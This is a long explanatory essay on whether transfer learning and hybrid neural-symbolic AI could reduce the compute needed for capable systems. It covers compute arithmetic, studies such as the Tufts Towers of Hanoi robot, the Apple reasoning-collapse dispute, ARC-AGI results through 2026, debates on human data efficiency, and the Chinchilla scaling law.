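# Could data-efficient transfer learning and hybrid neural-symbolic AI reduce the compute needed for capable systems?

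## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI model. The amount developers use has grown exponentially since 2012. A summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 on the law blog Inside Privacy lists this growth as one of three drivers of recent progress, along with better algorithms and larger, higher-quality datasets.

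Some researchers argue that transfer learning and hybrid neural-symbolic AI can make AI systems capable without ever more compute. Transfer learning reuses what a model learned on one task or dataset, so a new task needs little new data. Hybrid neural-symbolic AI, also called neurosymbolic AI, combines a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers) with a program that follows explicit rules. The network then has less to learn because the rules cover part of the task.

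A kidney detector from Bangalore is a small example of transfer learning. Husanjot Chahal and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe it in Scientific American's *‘Small Data’ Are Also Crucial for Machine Learning*. Researchers took an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled pictures, and retrained it on 45 ultrasound images to locate kidneys. The city, task and number of training images match those in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Deep Transfer Learning for Medical Images*, a 2017 study by Ravishankar, Sudhakar and colleagues. They had 90 scans, half for training and half for testing, and a clinical expert drew a box around the kidney in each. An older detector based on hand-designed texture features failed on 12 of the 45 test scans. The retrained network failed on 10, and averaging the outputs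 of the two methods reduced the failures to 3.

A gap of two scans between the network and the older detector could easily be luck. Ravishankar and colleagues did not train a network from scratch on the same 45 images, and they gave no figures for compute. Their result shows that transfer can work with very little data, but not how much compute it saves.

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) tested a hybrid system on a simulated robot arm that plays Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a tower of blocks one at a time and may never put a larger block on a smaller one. A rule-based planner chose the order of the moves, and small neural networks steered the arm through each move. They compared the hybrid with π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. After further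 training on 300 demonstrations, the better of two π0 versions solved the three-block puzzle in 34% of attempts. The hybrid solved it in 95% after training on 50 demonstrations of simple stacking moves. According to Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, training took 34 minutes for the hybrid and more than a day and a half for the VLA, and the hybrid's training used about 1% as much energy. The comparison does measure a saving, but the puzzle suits a planner about as well as any task could, because its rules are few, complete and never in doubt.

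### How to count compute

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Training runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Inference means running the trained model on new inputs with its parameters fixed. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

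For the standard kind of language model, a simple rule gives the training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed during training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Producing an output takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Training must then work backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass adds about four operations, two to pass the error back from layer to layer and two to calculate the change for each parameter. Inference needs only the first two operations, or 2 × N per token.

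OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. Six times 175 billion times 300 billion gives roughly 3 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) for training. Running the model takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so users would have to process some 900 billion tokens before running it had used as much compute as training it. The rule is approximate because it leaves out computation that grows with the length of the text being processed. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

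D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. An epoch is one full pass over the training data, so ten epochs over 30 billion tokens take as much compute as one epoch over 300 billion. A method can therefore improve data efficiency (how little distinct data it needs to reach a given performance) while worsening compute efficiency (how little compute it needs). For example, a method that matches an older one with a tenth of the data, but makes twenty passes over it instead of one, is ten times as data-efficient and uses twice the compute.

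Pretraining is the first, compute-intensive training of a general model on a large body of data. Fine-tuning, the usual method of transfer learning, trains that model further on a smaller, specific dataset. What counts as a small dataset depends on the model. *Small Data Explainer* (Hackenberg, Connor and colleagues, 2025) treats training a specialized language model on thousands of documents as a small-data problem, while a simple statistical model of patients runs into difficulty only below a few dozen patients. In distillation, a student model, usually a smaller one, learns from the outputs of a teacher model.

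A symbolic component is a program that works on explicit symbols by stated rules, such as a planner, a logic solver or a proof checker. In *The Next Decade in AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2020) explains the appeal with school algebra. The equation y = x + 2 holds for every value of the variable x, including values nobody has tried. A programmer can write this rule without training data, whereas a network has to learn it from examples and may learn something else. Proponents of hybrids hope to save data and compute by writing such rules directly instead of training a network to learn them.

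Definitions of a hybrid vary in strictness. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet) counts a system as neurosymbolic only if symbolic structures with well-defined meanings take a direct part in learning or inference. Some such limit is necessary because, as Marcus points out, the software that specifies and runs neural networks is itself symbol-manipulating code, so a loose enough definition would make every AI system a hybrid.

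### Four costs

The cost of an AI system includes pretraining a general model, adapting it, running it, and paying people to supply data or rules. Discussions of "efficient AI" often fail to separate these four costs, although reducing one can leave the others unchanged or even raise them.

The first two differ greatly for GPT-3. Fine-tuning all of its parameters on a million tokens takes about 10¹⁸ FLOP, some 300,000 times less than pretraining did. If a thousand organizations each did this, together they would use a third of one percent of the compute used in the original training run. Each would get a capable model with very little additional compute, but the world's total compute use would hardly change, because the pretraining still had to happen. Transfer learning lets many users share one pretraining run, so it would reduce the total only where people would otherwise have trained many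 large models separately.

In the kidney study, whoever trained the ImageNet classifier had already done the pretraining, which relied on people sorting millions of pictures into categories. The robot study's energy comparison excludes π0's pretraining. Including it would increase the hybrid's advantage on this one puzzle, but π0's pretraining can serve many different tasks, while the hybrid's planner and controllers serve only a family of block-stacking problems. A solver inferred the hybrid's rules from the demonstrations, but people had to label the transitions between states that the solver used. An ordinary script that could already do the task generated the demonstrations for both systems.

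The compute needed to run a system should be examined just as skeptically. A system that answers each question by searching through millions of candidate steps may need little compute to train but a lot to run.

### From small data to small compute

The argument that AI can do with less began, in its policy form, as an argument about data. Chahal, Toner and Rahkovsky (2021), in *Small Data’s Big AI Potential*, wrote a brief for CSET against the common view that whoever holds the most data will lead in AI, a view that favored China. They sorted the alternatives into five overlapping categories:

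- Transfer learning: an app for rare birds starts from a general image classifier and needs only a handful of photos of each species.
- Data labeling: a skin-cancer model, after training on 100 labeled photos, picks out the 100 further photos whose labels would teach it most.
- Artificial data generation: design software renders realistic pictures of everyday objects to enlarge a set of photographs.
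- Bayesian methods: a monitor for earthquakes and nuclear tests has knowledge of seismology built in before it meets any data.
- Reinforcement learning: a program learns a video game by trial and error.

Transfer learning had the fastest-growing research literature of the five. The brief rarely mentions compute, and what it does say is evidence against a saving. Chahal and colleagues concede that reinforcement learning often takes "immense computing resources"; they include it because its data are generated during training, often in a simulator, rather than collected and labeled beforehand. In an endnote, they add that dependence on compute and rare expertise may continue to hold smaller organizations back. Chahal and Toner do suggest a compute saving in their Scientific American article, where they write that starting from a pretrained model speeds up training and "could also reduce" the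 computing resources it takes. They add that transfer works poorly when the old and new tasks differ too much, which happens in medical imaging, among other fields.

Marcus contrasted his hybrid proposal with the field's pursuit of ever-larger training sets and "more and more compute", but his main complaint was that the resulting systems were unreliable outside the conditions of their training. In a footnote, he wondered whether something that needed less data and energy might one day replace deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks). Vincent Carchidi, a defense analyst, recommended both transfer learning and hybrids to the Pentagon in *Don't Neglect 'Small-Data' AI*, a 2023 opinion piece in Defense One. He argued that both need less data and that hybrids also use less energy. By 2026 Marcus was making the efficiency argument too. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic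 AI*, he cited the energy figures from the robot study and concluded that different jobs call for different tools.

Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious version of the claim in *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*. Scaling laws are fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as parameters, data or compute grow, and developers have used them to justify ever-larger training runs. Velasquez and colleagues object to the money and energy these runs use. They cite an estimate of $191 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra, and they calculate that training GPT-3 took about 400 times the energy a human brain uses in its first 18 years (though any number of people can use the resulting model). The expense shuts out university researchers. "Historically, there was a much more level playing field in AI," Velasquez told the University of Colorado Boulder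 (2025).

Velasquez and colleagues base their remedy on a picture of training as movement over a landscape of hills and valleys, where height stands for error. Networks learn easily where the landscape is smooth but badly where it is sharp, and current practice smooths it by adding data and parameters. They would instead translate the network's state into symbols at the sharp places, apply rules to those symbols, and translate the result back. Small networks would then be enough for the smooth stretches. They present this as a vision, with a diagram but no experiment of their own.

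Velasquez and colleagues draw their evidence from existing systems. In one, researchers extracted common-sense knowledge from GPT-3 and used it to train a model a hundred times smaller that did better than GPT-3 at common-sense reasoning. The claim that hybrids can shrink models a hundredfold comes from this result, but the small model was distilled from GPT-3 and could not have existed without it. Velasquez and colleagues acknowledge this, and hope that symbolic knowledge will one day make it unnecessary to train the large models. Their better example for that hope is PhysORD, which predicts how a vehicle will move off-road and has physical conservation laws built in. It matched the best existing system with 1% of the training data, 0.1% of the training time and 96.9% fewer parameters. PhysORD was not distilled from a large model, but vehicle motion is a narrow subject whose laws physicists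 wrote down long ago. Velasquez and colleagues end by calling their approach complementary to scaling, despite the word "antithesis" in their title.

### Three claims of different strength

People who say that AI could manage with less compute may mean any of the following:

1. Adapting an existing model to a new task is cheap.
2. In domains with clear rules, a hybrid costs less than a purely neural system of the same ability.
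3. General capability itself could need far less compute than it does now.

The arithmetic of fine-tuning nearly settles the first claim, provided that a suitable model exists and the new task is close enough to what it has learned. The robot study and PhysORD support the second, but it is still unclear how much useful work has such clear rules and who would supply them. Only the third would change how much compute the developers of leading models need, and it does not follow from the other two. Adapting a model with little compute depends on someone having already used a lot of compute to train it, and a planner built on the rules of a puzzle does not help with an ambiguous email.

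### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is the classic statement of the opposing view. Sutton argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit compute turn out to be the most effective, "by a large margin". His explanation is that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades but looks fixed over the few years of a research project, and at a fixed budget one of the only ways to improve a system is to build in human knowledge. Once compute gets cheaper, he argues, a simpler method that can use more of it does better, and the built-in knowledge becomes an obstacle because it has made the system too complicated to scale.

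Sutton gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go programs also succeeded through search twenty years later, combined with learning by self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, statistical models beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed edge detectors and geometric shapes.

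Sutton grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", so he would expect a hybrid to win at today's budget, as the robot planner did. He disagrees with the hybrid camp about what happens to that lead once the competing neural system gets a hundred times the compute. He says the two approaches need not conflict but tend to in practice, because researchers who give time and loyalty to one have less for the other.

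Marcus replies that games, speech recognition and object classification are closed-ended problems, and that compute has disappointed on open-ended ones such as common sense and conversation. This reply was stronger in 2020, when his test case was GPT-2, the small predecessor of GPT-3. In *How large language models need symbolism*, Deng and Li (2025) argue for adding symbols, but they grant that scaled-up language models now excel at mathematics, medical, legal and coding exams. They argue more narrowly that scaling works only where data are abundant, and that data are often scarce at the frontier of research.

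Velasquez and colleagues make a related argument about devices and fields where neither data nor compute can grow much, and Sutton's premise of ever-cheaper computation is indeed weaker there. They also offer a counterexample in AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft that first learned from 987,000 replays of matches by strong human players. Without those replays it did worse than amateurs, though they admit that longer training might have closed the gap. The example is also weaker because the human knowledge entered as training data, which is closer to pretraining than to writing down rules.

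Part of the disagreement is over what counts as symbolic. Sutton names learning and search as two methods that seem to scale without limit. Marcus counts AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that mastered Go, as a hybrid because it combines neural networks with a search through an explicit tree of possible moves. Both can therefore cite AlphaGo in support. Sutton objects to built-in human knowledge, so a planner or prover that simply explores more possibilities as compute grows is a general method in his sense, even though it works on symbols. Such a component may well make a system more capable for the same training compute, but it does this by using compute when the system runs.

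## Where deep learning falls short, on tests and against human learners

The argument for switching to transfer learning or hybrid systems depends on deep learning having faults that more compute will not fix. Critics point out that neural networks fail certain tests and need far more data than people do. Many of the reported test failures are now out of date. The data gap is real, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that capable systems could be built with less compute.

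### Marcus's list from 2018

Marcus (2018) listed ten weaknesses of deep learning in *Deep Learning*, two years before his hybrid proposal. The three that matter most for compute are that networks need enormous numbers of examples, generalize badly beyond them, and become unreliable when an answer takes several steps of inference.

His example of data hunger is the made-up word "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A person who hears this definition once can say whether they have any schmisters. The networks of 2018 could not learn from a definition and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

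Marcus traced most of the list to poor generalization, which he had demonstrated in 1997 with a small experiment. He trained networks to copy numbers written in binary, with one output for each digit, and used only even numbers for training. The networks then copied some even numbers that were not in the training data but failed on every odd number, giving 14 for 15, for example. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last output never had to be 1 during training. Adding layers did not help, although a one-line program that copies its input works for odd and even numbers alike.

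The much larger networks of the 2010s failed in similar ways. A program that had learned the video game Breakout played badly after researchers changed the paddle's height. In a test of sixteen question-answering models, adding an irrelevant sentence to the passage cut mean accuracy from 75% to 36%. Marcus thought deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.

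Current language models handle schmisters and polyester salads easily. Part of the reason is an approach Marcus himself suggested, unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from raw material without human labels, for instance by predicting the next frame of a film. Language models learn by predicting the next word. A model pretrained in this way can often pick up a new word or notation from one example, but developers achieved this by using far more data and compute for pretraining than anyone used in 2018.

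### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple, revived the complaint about multi-step reasoning. It tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. Questions from public math exams may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers used four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time, and a simulator checked every move. They compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek with and without reasoning, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

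On small puzzles, the plain models did as well as the reasoning models or better, with fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Claude was nearly perfect at five disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight.

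Two further findings made the result look worse than an ordinary loss of accuracy. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzle grew, although they had plenty of tokens left. And when Shojaee and colleagues put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The second finding matters more for hybrids, because an ordinary program can carry out a known procedure with very little compute.

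In the best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. The Decoder, a news site, later reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes. Marcus dismissed it on those grounds and called the replies to Apple in general "weak sauce", but some of Lawsen's points were right.

The clearest problem is with River Crossing, another of the four puzzles. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple included such cases and counted them as failures. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted the puzzle to smaller cases, and replied that models already failed with three pairs, a case that takes only 11 moves to solve.

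Lawsen also blamed the length of the answers. A hard token limit cannot explain a collapse at eight disks, because at about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12. Lawsen's explanation was that models stop before they reach the limit. In one replication, models had written that they would stop to avoid making the list too long. Shojaee and colleagues responded that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, which is an error rather than an early stop.

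Longer answers are more likely to contain errors, even when a model is nearly always right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets T tokens in a row right with probability pᵀ. By Lawsen's figures, a model with 99.99% accuracy per token has about a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error, and a model with 99.9% accuracy has less than a 0.005% chance. Lawsen objected to treating this as a basic limit, because a model can change its approach. When asked for a short program that prints the solution, several models succeeded with 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Shojaee and colleagues had deliberately excluded tools because they wanted to test whether a model could reason through the steps, and it may have memorized such a program.

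The most useful reply is a replication. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model no longer had to give a long answer, but it still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, struggling at four disks and often moving disks back and forth endlessly. On River Crossing, by contrast, when given only solvable cases, Gemini reliably managed 100 pairs with a boat for four. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves are valid. It had little trouble with a boat for two, the kind of case Apple had tested on other models.

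So the Hanoi failure was real in 2025, while a good part of the River Crossing failure came from the test. Whether the Hanoi failure is strong evidence about intelligence is a separate question. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, a Communications of the ACM essay on the Apple paper, Marcus concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but replies that people invented computers to do such tedious work for them.

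There are now two ways around the problem. One is to split the puzzle among many separate calls to language models. The system described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this and solved 20 disks, over a million moves, without a mistake. This fix for unreliable steps is purely neural, but it uses a lot of compute because a language model has to work out moves that a few lines of code could print in seconds.

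The other way is to let the model write the code. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models on circuit problems that need a long chain of exact steps. On the deepest problems, accuracy was 1% without tools and 88% (44 of 50 problems) with a tool for running code. Exact computation over many steps was therefore still a weakness in 2026, and symbolic programs largely corrected it. But in this case the large pretrained model wrote the program, so the method saves steps at run time without reducing the compute needed for pretraining.

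### Which failings remain in late 2026

Performance on unfamiliar puzzles has changed the most. The AI researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns something new. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People can do this without training. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the annual contest, at least two members of the public solved each task. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

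Models at first scored close to zero on both tests. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported that leading models scored under 1% when it launched ARC-AGI-3. The later scores come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026); *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on this year's results; and the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

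| Test | Date | System | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% | Chollet and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | contest winner | 24.03% | Faisal |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Poetiq, a system that refines a model's answers | 54% | IntuitionLabs |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% | IntuitionLabs |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | contest winner | 91.25% | Faisal |
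| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | leading models | under 1% | ARC Prize Foundation |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% with adapter | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% with adapter | Faisal |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% standard | Faisal |

GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

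The two ARC-AGI-3 figures for each Astra model come from different software around the same network. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long sessions. OpenAI reported the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Part of the models' apparent inability to learn therefore came from the software's poor record-keeping, which developers could fix without any training.

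ARC-AGI-3 is also a rare test that compares how much experience a machine and people needed on the same new task. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra with the adapter was more data-efficient than people. It used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

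But that run cost $17,332, while human players received about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for completing it. ARC Prize estimates that powering a player's brain would cost 0.067 cents of electricity a game. The price of a model run covers hardware and profit as well as electricity, so these figures do not give a ratio of compute. Still, the model needed less experience than the players but used far more energy, even before counting its pretraining.

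Some of this cost is avoidable. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built on an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on limited hardware. Its agents write programs that transform the grids, test them and revise the results. The entry scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard using four modest graphics chips for twelve hours. This approach greatly reduced running costs, but someone else had already paid for the model's pretraining. Another entry, a network of only 76 million parameters trained from scratch, scored 35.69%.

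Marcus's complaint about weak generalization therefore no longer holds in the form he gave it, and his complaint about unreliable multi-step reasoning now applies much more narrowly. Faisal says that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for over 160 years. If so, a system that loses its place in a long list of disk moves can still contribute to a very long argument.

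Models perform less impressively on ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These faults are closer to poor judgment than to the logical errors a planner or proof checker would catch, and it is hard to see which explicit rule would fix them.

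Marcus still expects hybrids to win. In 2026 he wrote that neurosymbolic AI looked like a stronger starting point, with the potential to generalize better and run more efficiently, and that he would rather see the next trillion dollars go to hybrids than to language models alone. He thinks the Tufts robot study vindicates the Apple paper, because there too a neural model failed when the Hanoi puzzle grew. But he also says the approach is no panacea. The Tufts hybrid was built for one purpose, and Marcus would like a general system that can determine what each task requires. GPT-6 Astra may be the closest so far. It wrote its ARC-AGI-3 notes in its own compact algebra, and in a separate test with a tool for running code, it built maze solvers and planners for individual games. That would support Marcus's view that symbols are valuable, but not the hope that AI will need less compute, since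 a very large network produced the algebra and the programs.

### How much less data people need

The criticism of deep learning that has lasted best is that it needs too much data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour will have encountered some 200 million by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, though it is 50,000-fold at ten trillion tokens and reaches a millionfold at 200 trillion.

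Patel sees the same gap in skills that models learn after pretraining. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but to teach a model an office skill, AI companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules, and the model may then attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. Patel compares this to a student who needs decades of courses with hundreds of professors to learn how to format a Word document. Patel attributes most recent progress to broader training data and thinks models' ability to learn from each example has improved little.

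Patel argues that evolution could not have done the equivalent of pretraining for people, because the genome is too small. It holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. He thinks evolution may have found good settings and goals for learning, but the learning itself must happen within a lifetime. He adds that evolution would not explain why a pretrained model still needs hundreds of experts to teach it, when an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers.

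Another objection is that children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including this sensory data raises their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, still far below a model's training data. He also points out that people who are blind or deaf from birth have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the extra data is unlikely to explain human intelligence. Larger networks might need less data, but he calculates that size alone could not close the gap.

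*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of this gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 or 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects, people and streets behave, so the driving lessons are what AI researchers would call fine-tuning.

The best evidence for this is a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, which the post describes. They removed visual cues that people rely on from a simple platform game in which a figure climbs ladders and avoids hazards. Some versions replaced recognizable objects with plain blocks. Others used background textures to hide which surfaces and ladders the player could use, or turned the game on its side so that gravity no longer pointed down. Most of these changes slowed people substantially. Masking the main object cues together raised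 the time to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorizing moves. A program that learned a smaller version of the game by trial and error was largely unaffected by losing the object cues, because it had never used them.

People learn a new game quickly, then, mainly because they already know what ladders and spikes are. Prior knowledge also explains the driving comparison well, and it fits the behavior of pretrained networks, which can also learn a new task from a few examples. It explains the language comparison less well, because Patel's 200 million words are a person's pretraining, and Dubey and colleagues tested adults who had finished theirs. Their experiment also does not show how much of the players' knowledge came from experience and how much from evolution.

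For language, the post relies on the data from a child's senses, which it counts very differently from Patel. It assumes that each eye has about a million nerve fibers carrying 10 bits a second each, but adds only a fifth for the second eye because the two views overlap. That gives 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the 200 million seconds a child is awake before the age of 12. By this count, a child receives more data than a leading language model, since the estimate is about 15 times the information in a training text of 40 trillion tokens.

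The two estimates differ by a factor of thousands because there is no agreed way to convert a view of a garden into tokens. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, replied under the post with the same point Patel makes about blind people and extended it to deafblind people. If people can lack most sensory data without losing general intelligence, that intelligence probably doesn't depend on the volume of the data. He also notes that a fair count would have to include the images in the models' own training data. Patel and Byrnes seem to have the stronger argument on this point. The post is right about driving and video games, but a large gap in language remains.

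### Whether less data would mean less compute

Closing that gap might not cut training compute in proportion to the data, because a model that learns from less data might need more parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. By the post's estimate, the brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which is around 15 times the rumored number of parameters in one of the largest current models. Evolution could add connections but could not lengthen childhood much, so the brain became a huge network that learns from little data.

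Treating each synapse as one parameter, the rule gives very different totals depending on what counts as data:

- With only the 200 million words, training would take about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than GPT-3 took.
- With 100 billion tokens, within Patel's range for all the senses, it would take about 9 × 10²⁵, or nearly 300 times as much as GPT-3.
- With 40 trillion tokens, which is nearer to the post's view of the senses, it would take about 3.6 × 10²⁸, or more than 100,000 times as much.

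None of these figures is an estimate of what a brain does. Synapses are not parameters, only some of them are active at any moment, and no known training method would produce a human mind from one pass over 200 million words. But the figures vary so widely that we can conclude little from the human example about how much compute general intelligence needs. It might need less than a language model from 2020, or far more than anyone has used.

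The post's main argument is about known methods, most of which gain data efficiency by using more compute. An important one is model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a model of its surroundings and then practices inside it. One such program, EfficientZero V2, played each of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours and beat the human score on 15 of them. It planned ahead over imagined moves and reused past experience, so it did much more computation for each real step. In another method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a model learns from pairs of related documents to write new ones on the same themes. With a fixed stock of text, this gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times more text would have given, but it required generating and processing the extra documents.

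There are exceptions. Lee and colleagues (2026), also cited in the post, first trained a language model on patterns from simple simulated grids, each following a hidden rule. The model then learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, so the method saved both data and compute. But a factor of 1.6 is tiny compared with a gap of 50,000, and according to the post, such savings will probably become rarer as researchers use up the easy ones.

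One commenter gave Solomonoff induction as the extreme case. This idealized method of prediction considers every program that could have produced the data. It learns from about as little data as any method could, but it requires infinite compute.

Byrnes guessed in 2025 that human-level AI running at human speed will need something like "one consumer gaming GPU", the graphics chip in a home computer, and that this would also be enough to train it from scratch. According to the post's reply, training will probably take more than a thousand times the compute of the best such chip.

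In his comments, Byrnes says his main reason is his low estimate of how much computation the brain performs, with human data efficiency as secondary support. He also rejects the idea that imagined practice explains the human advantage. Someone who replays a memory or plays chess in their head takes in little else at the time, so the imagined experience replaces sensory data instead of adding to it. A program that needs 40 million practice games still needs that many, even if it plays nearly all of them against an internal model.

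Byrnes proposes a fairer test of driving than the usual one. A general learning program would get the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours in a real car. He argues that no existing program could then drive as people do. If one could, he says, someone would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what the self-driving companies did. The post's author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla.

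Both sides therefore think better algorithms for learning from little data are possible, but they disagree about how much compute those algorithms would need. Nearly all known methods use more compute per example, which supports the post's view. Byrnes is talking about methods that nobody has published, so the known ones neither refute nor support his guess. His case depends on an estimate of the brain's computation, and the fact that humans learn from few examples adds little to it.

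Some investors are funding the search for such methods. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* describes Flapping Airplanes, which raised $180 million from GV, Sequoia and Index. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. It wants new measures of error for training, and it may replace gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters. Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, founded the other startup, Core Automation, to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. He was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion in funding.

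Tworek says he left OpenAI because this kind of fundamental research was no longer a priority there. Patel offers a reason why a large developer might neglect it. A company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so even very wasteful learning can be profitable. For a person, having to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth the effort. The startups' stated goals are also about data, so reaching them would not necessarily reduce anyone's spending on compute.

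## What scaling theory says about learning from less data

Scaling laws give a rough estimate of how much data a larger model can save and how much extra compute it needs. Making a model larger saves some data, but the compute required soon becomes impractical. A method that learned more from each token would save both data and compute, but the known laws describe existing methods and don't show whether a better one is possible.

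### The Chinchilla law

The most widely used law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average of −ln p over all predicted tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. The other letters are constants fitted to the researchers' measurements.

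E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a limited number of tokens. The exponents determine how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow. With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, ten times as many parameters cut the size term by about 54%, and ten times as many tokens cut the data term by about 48%.

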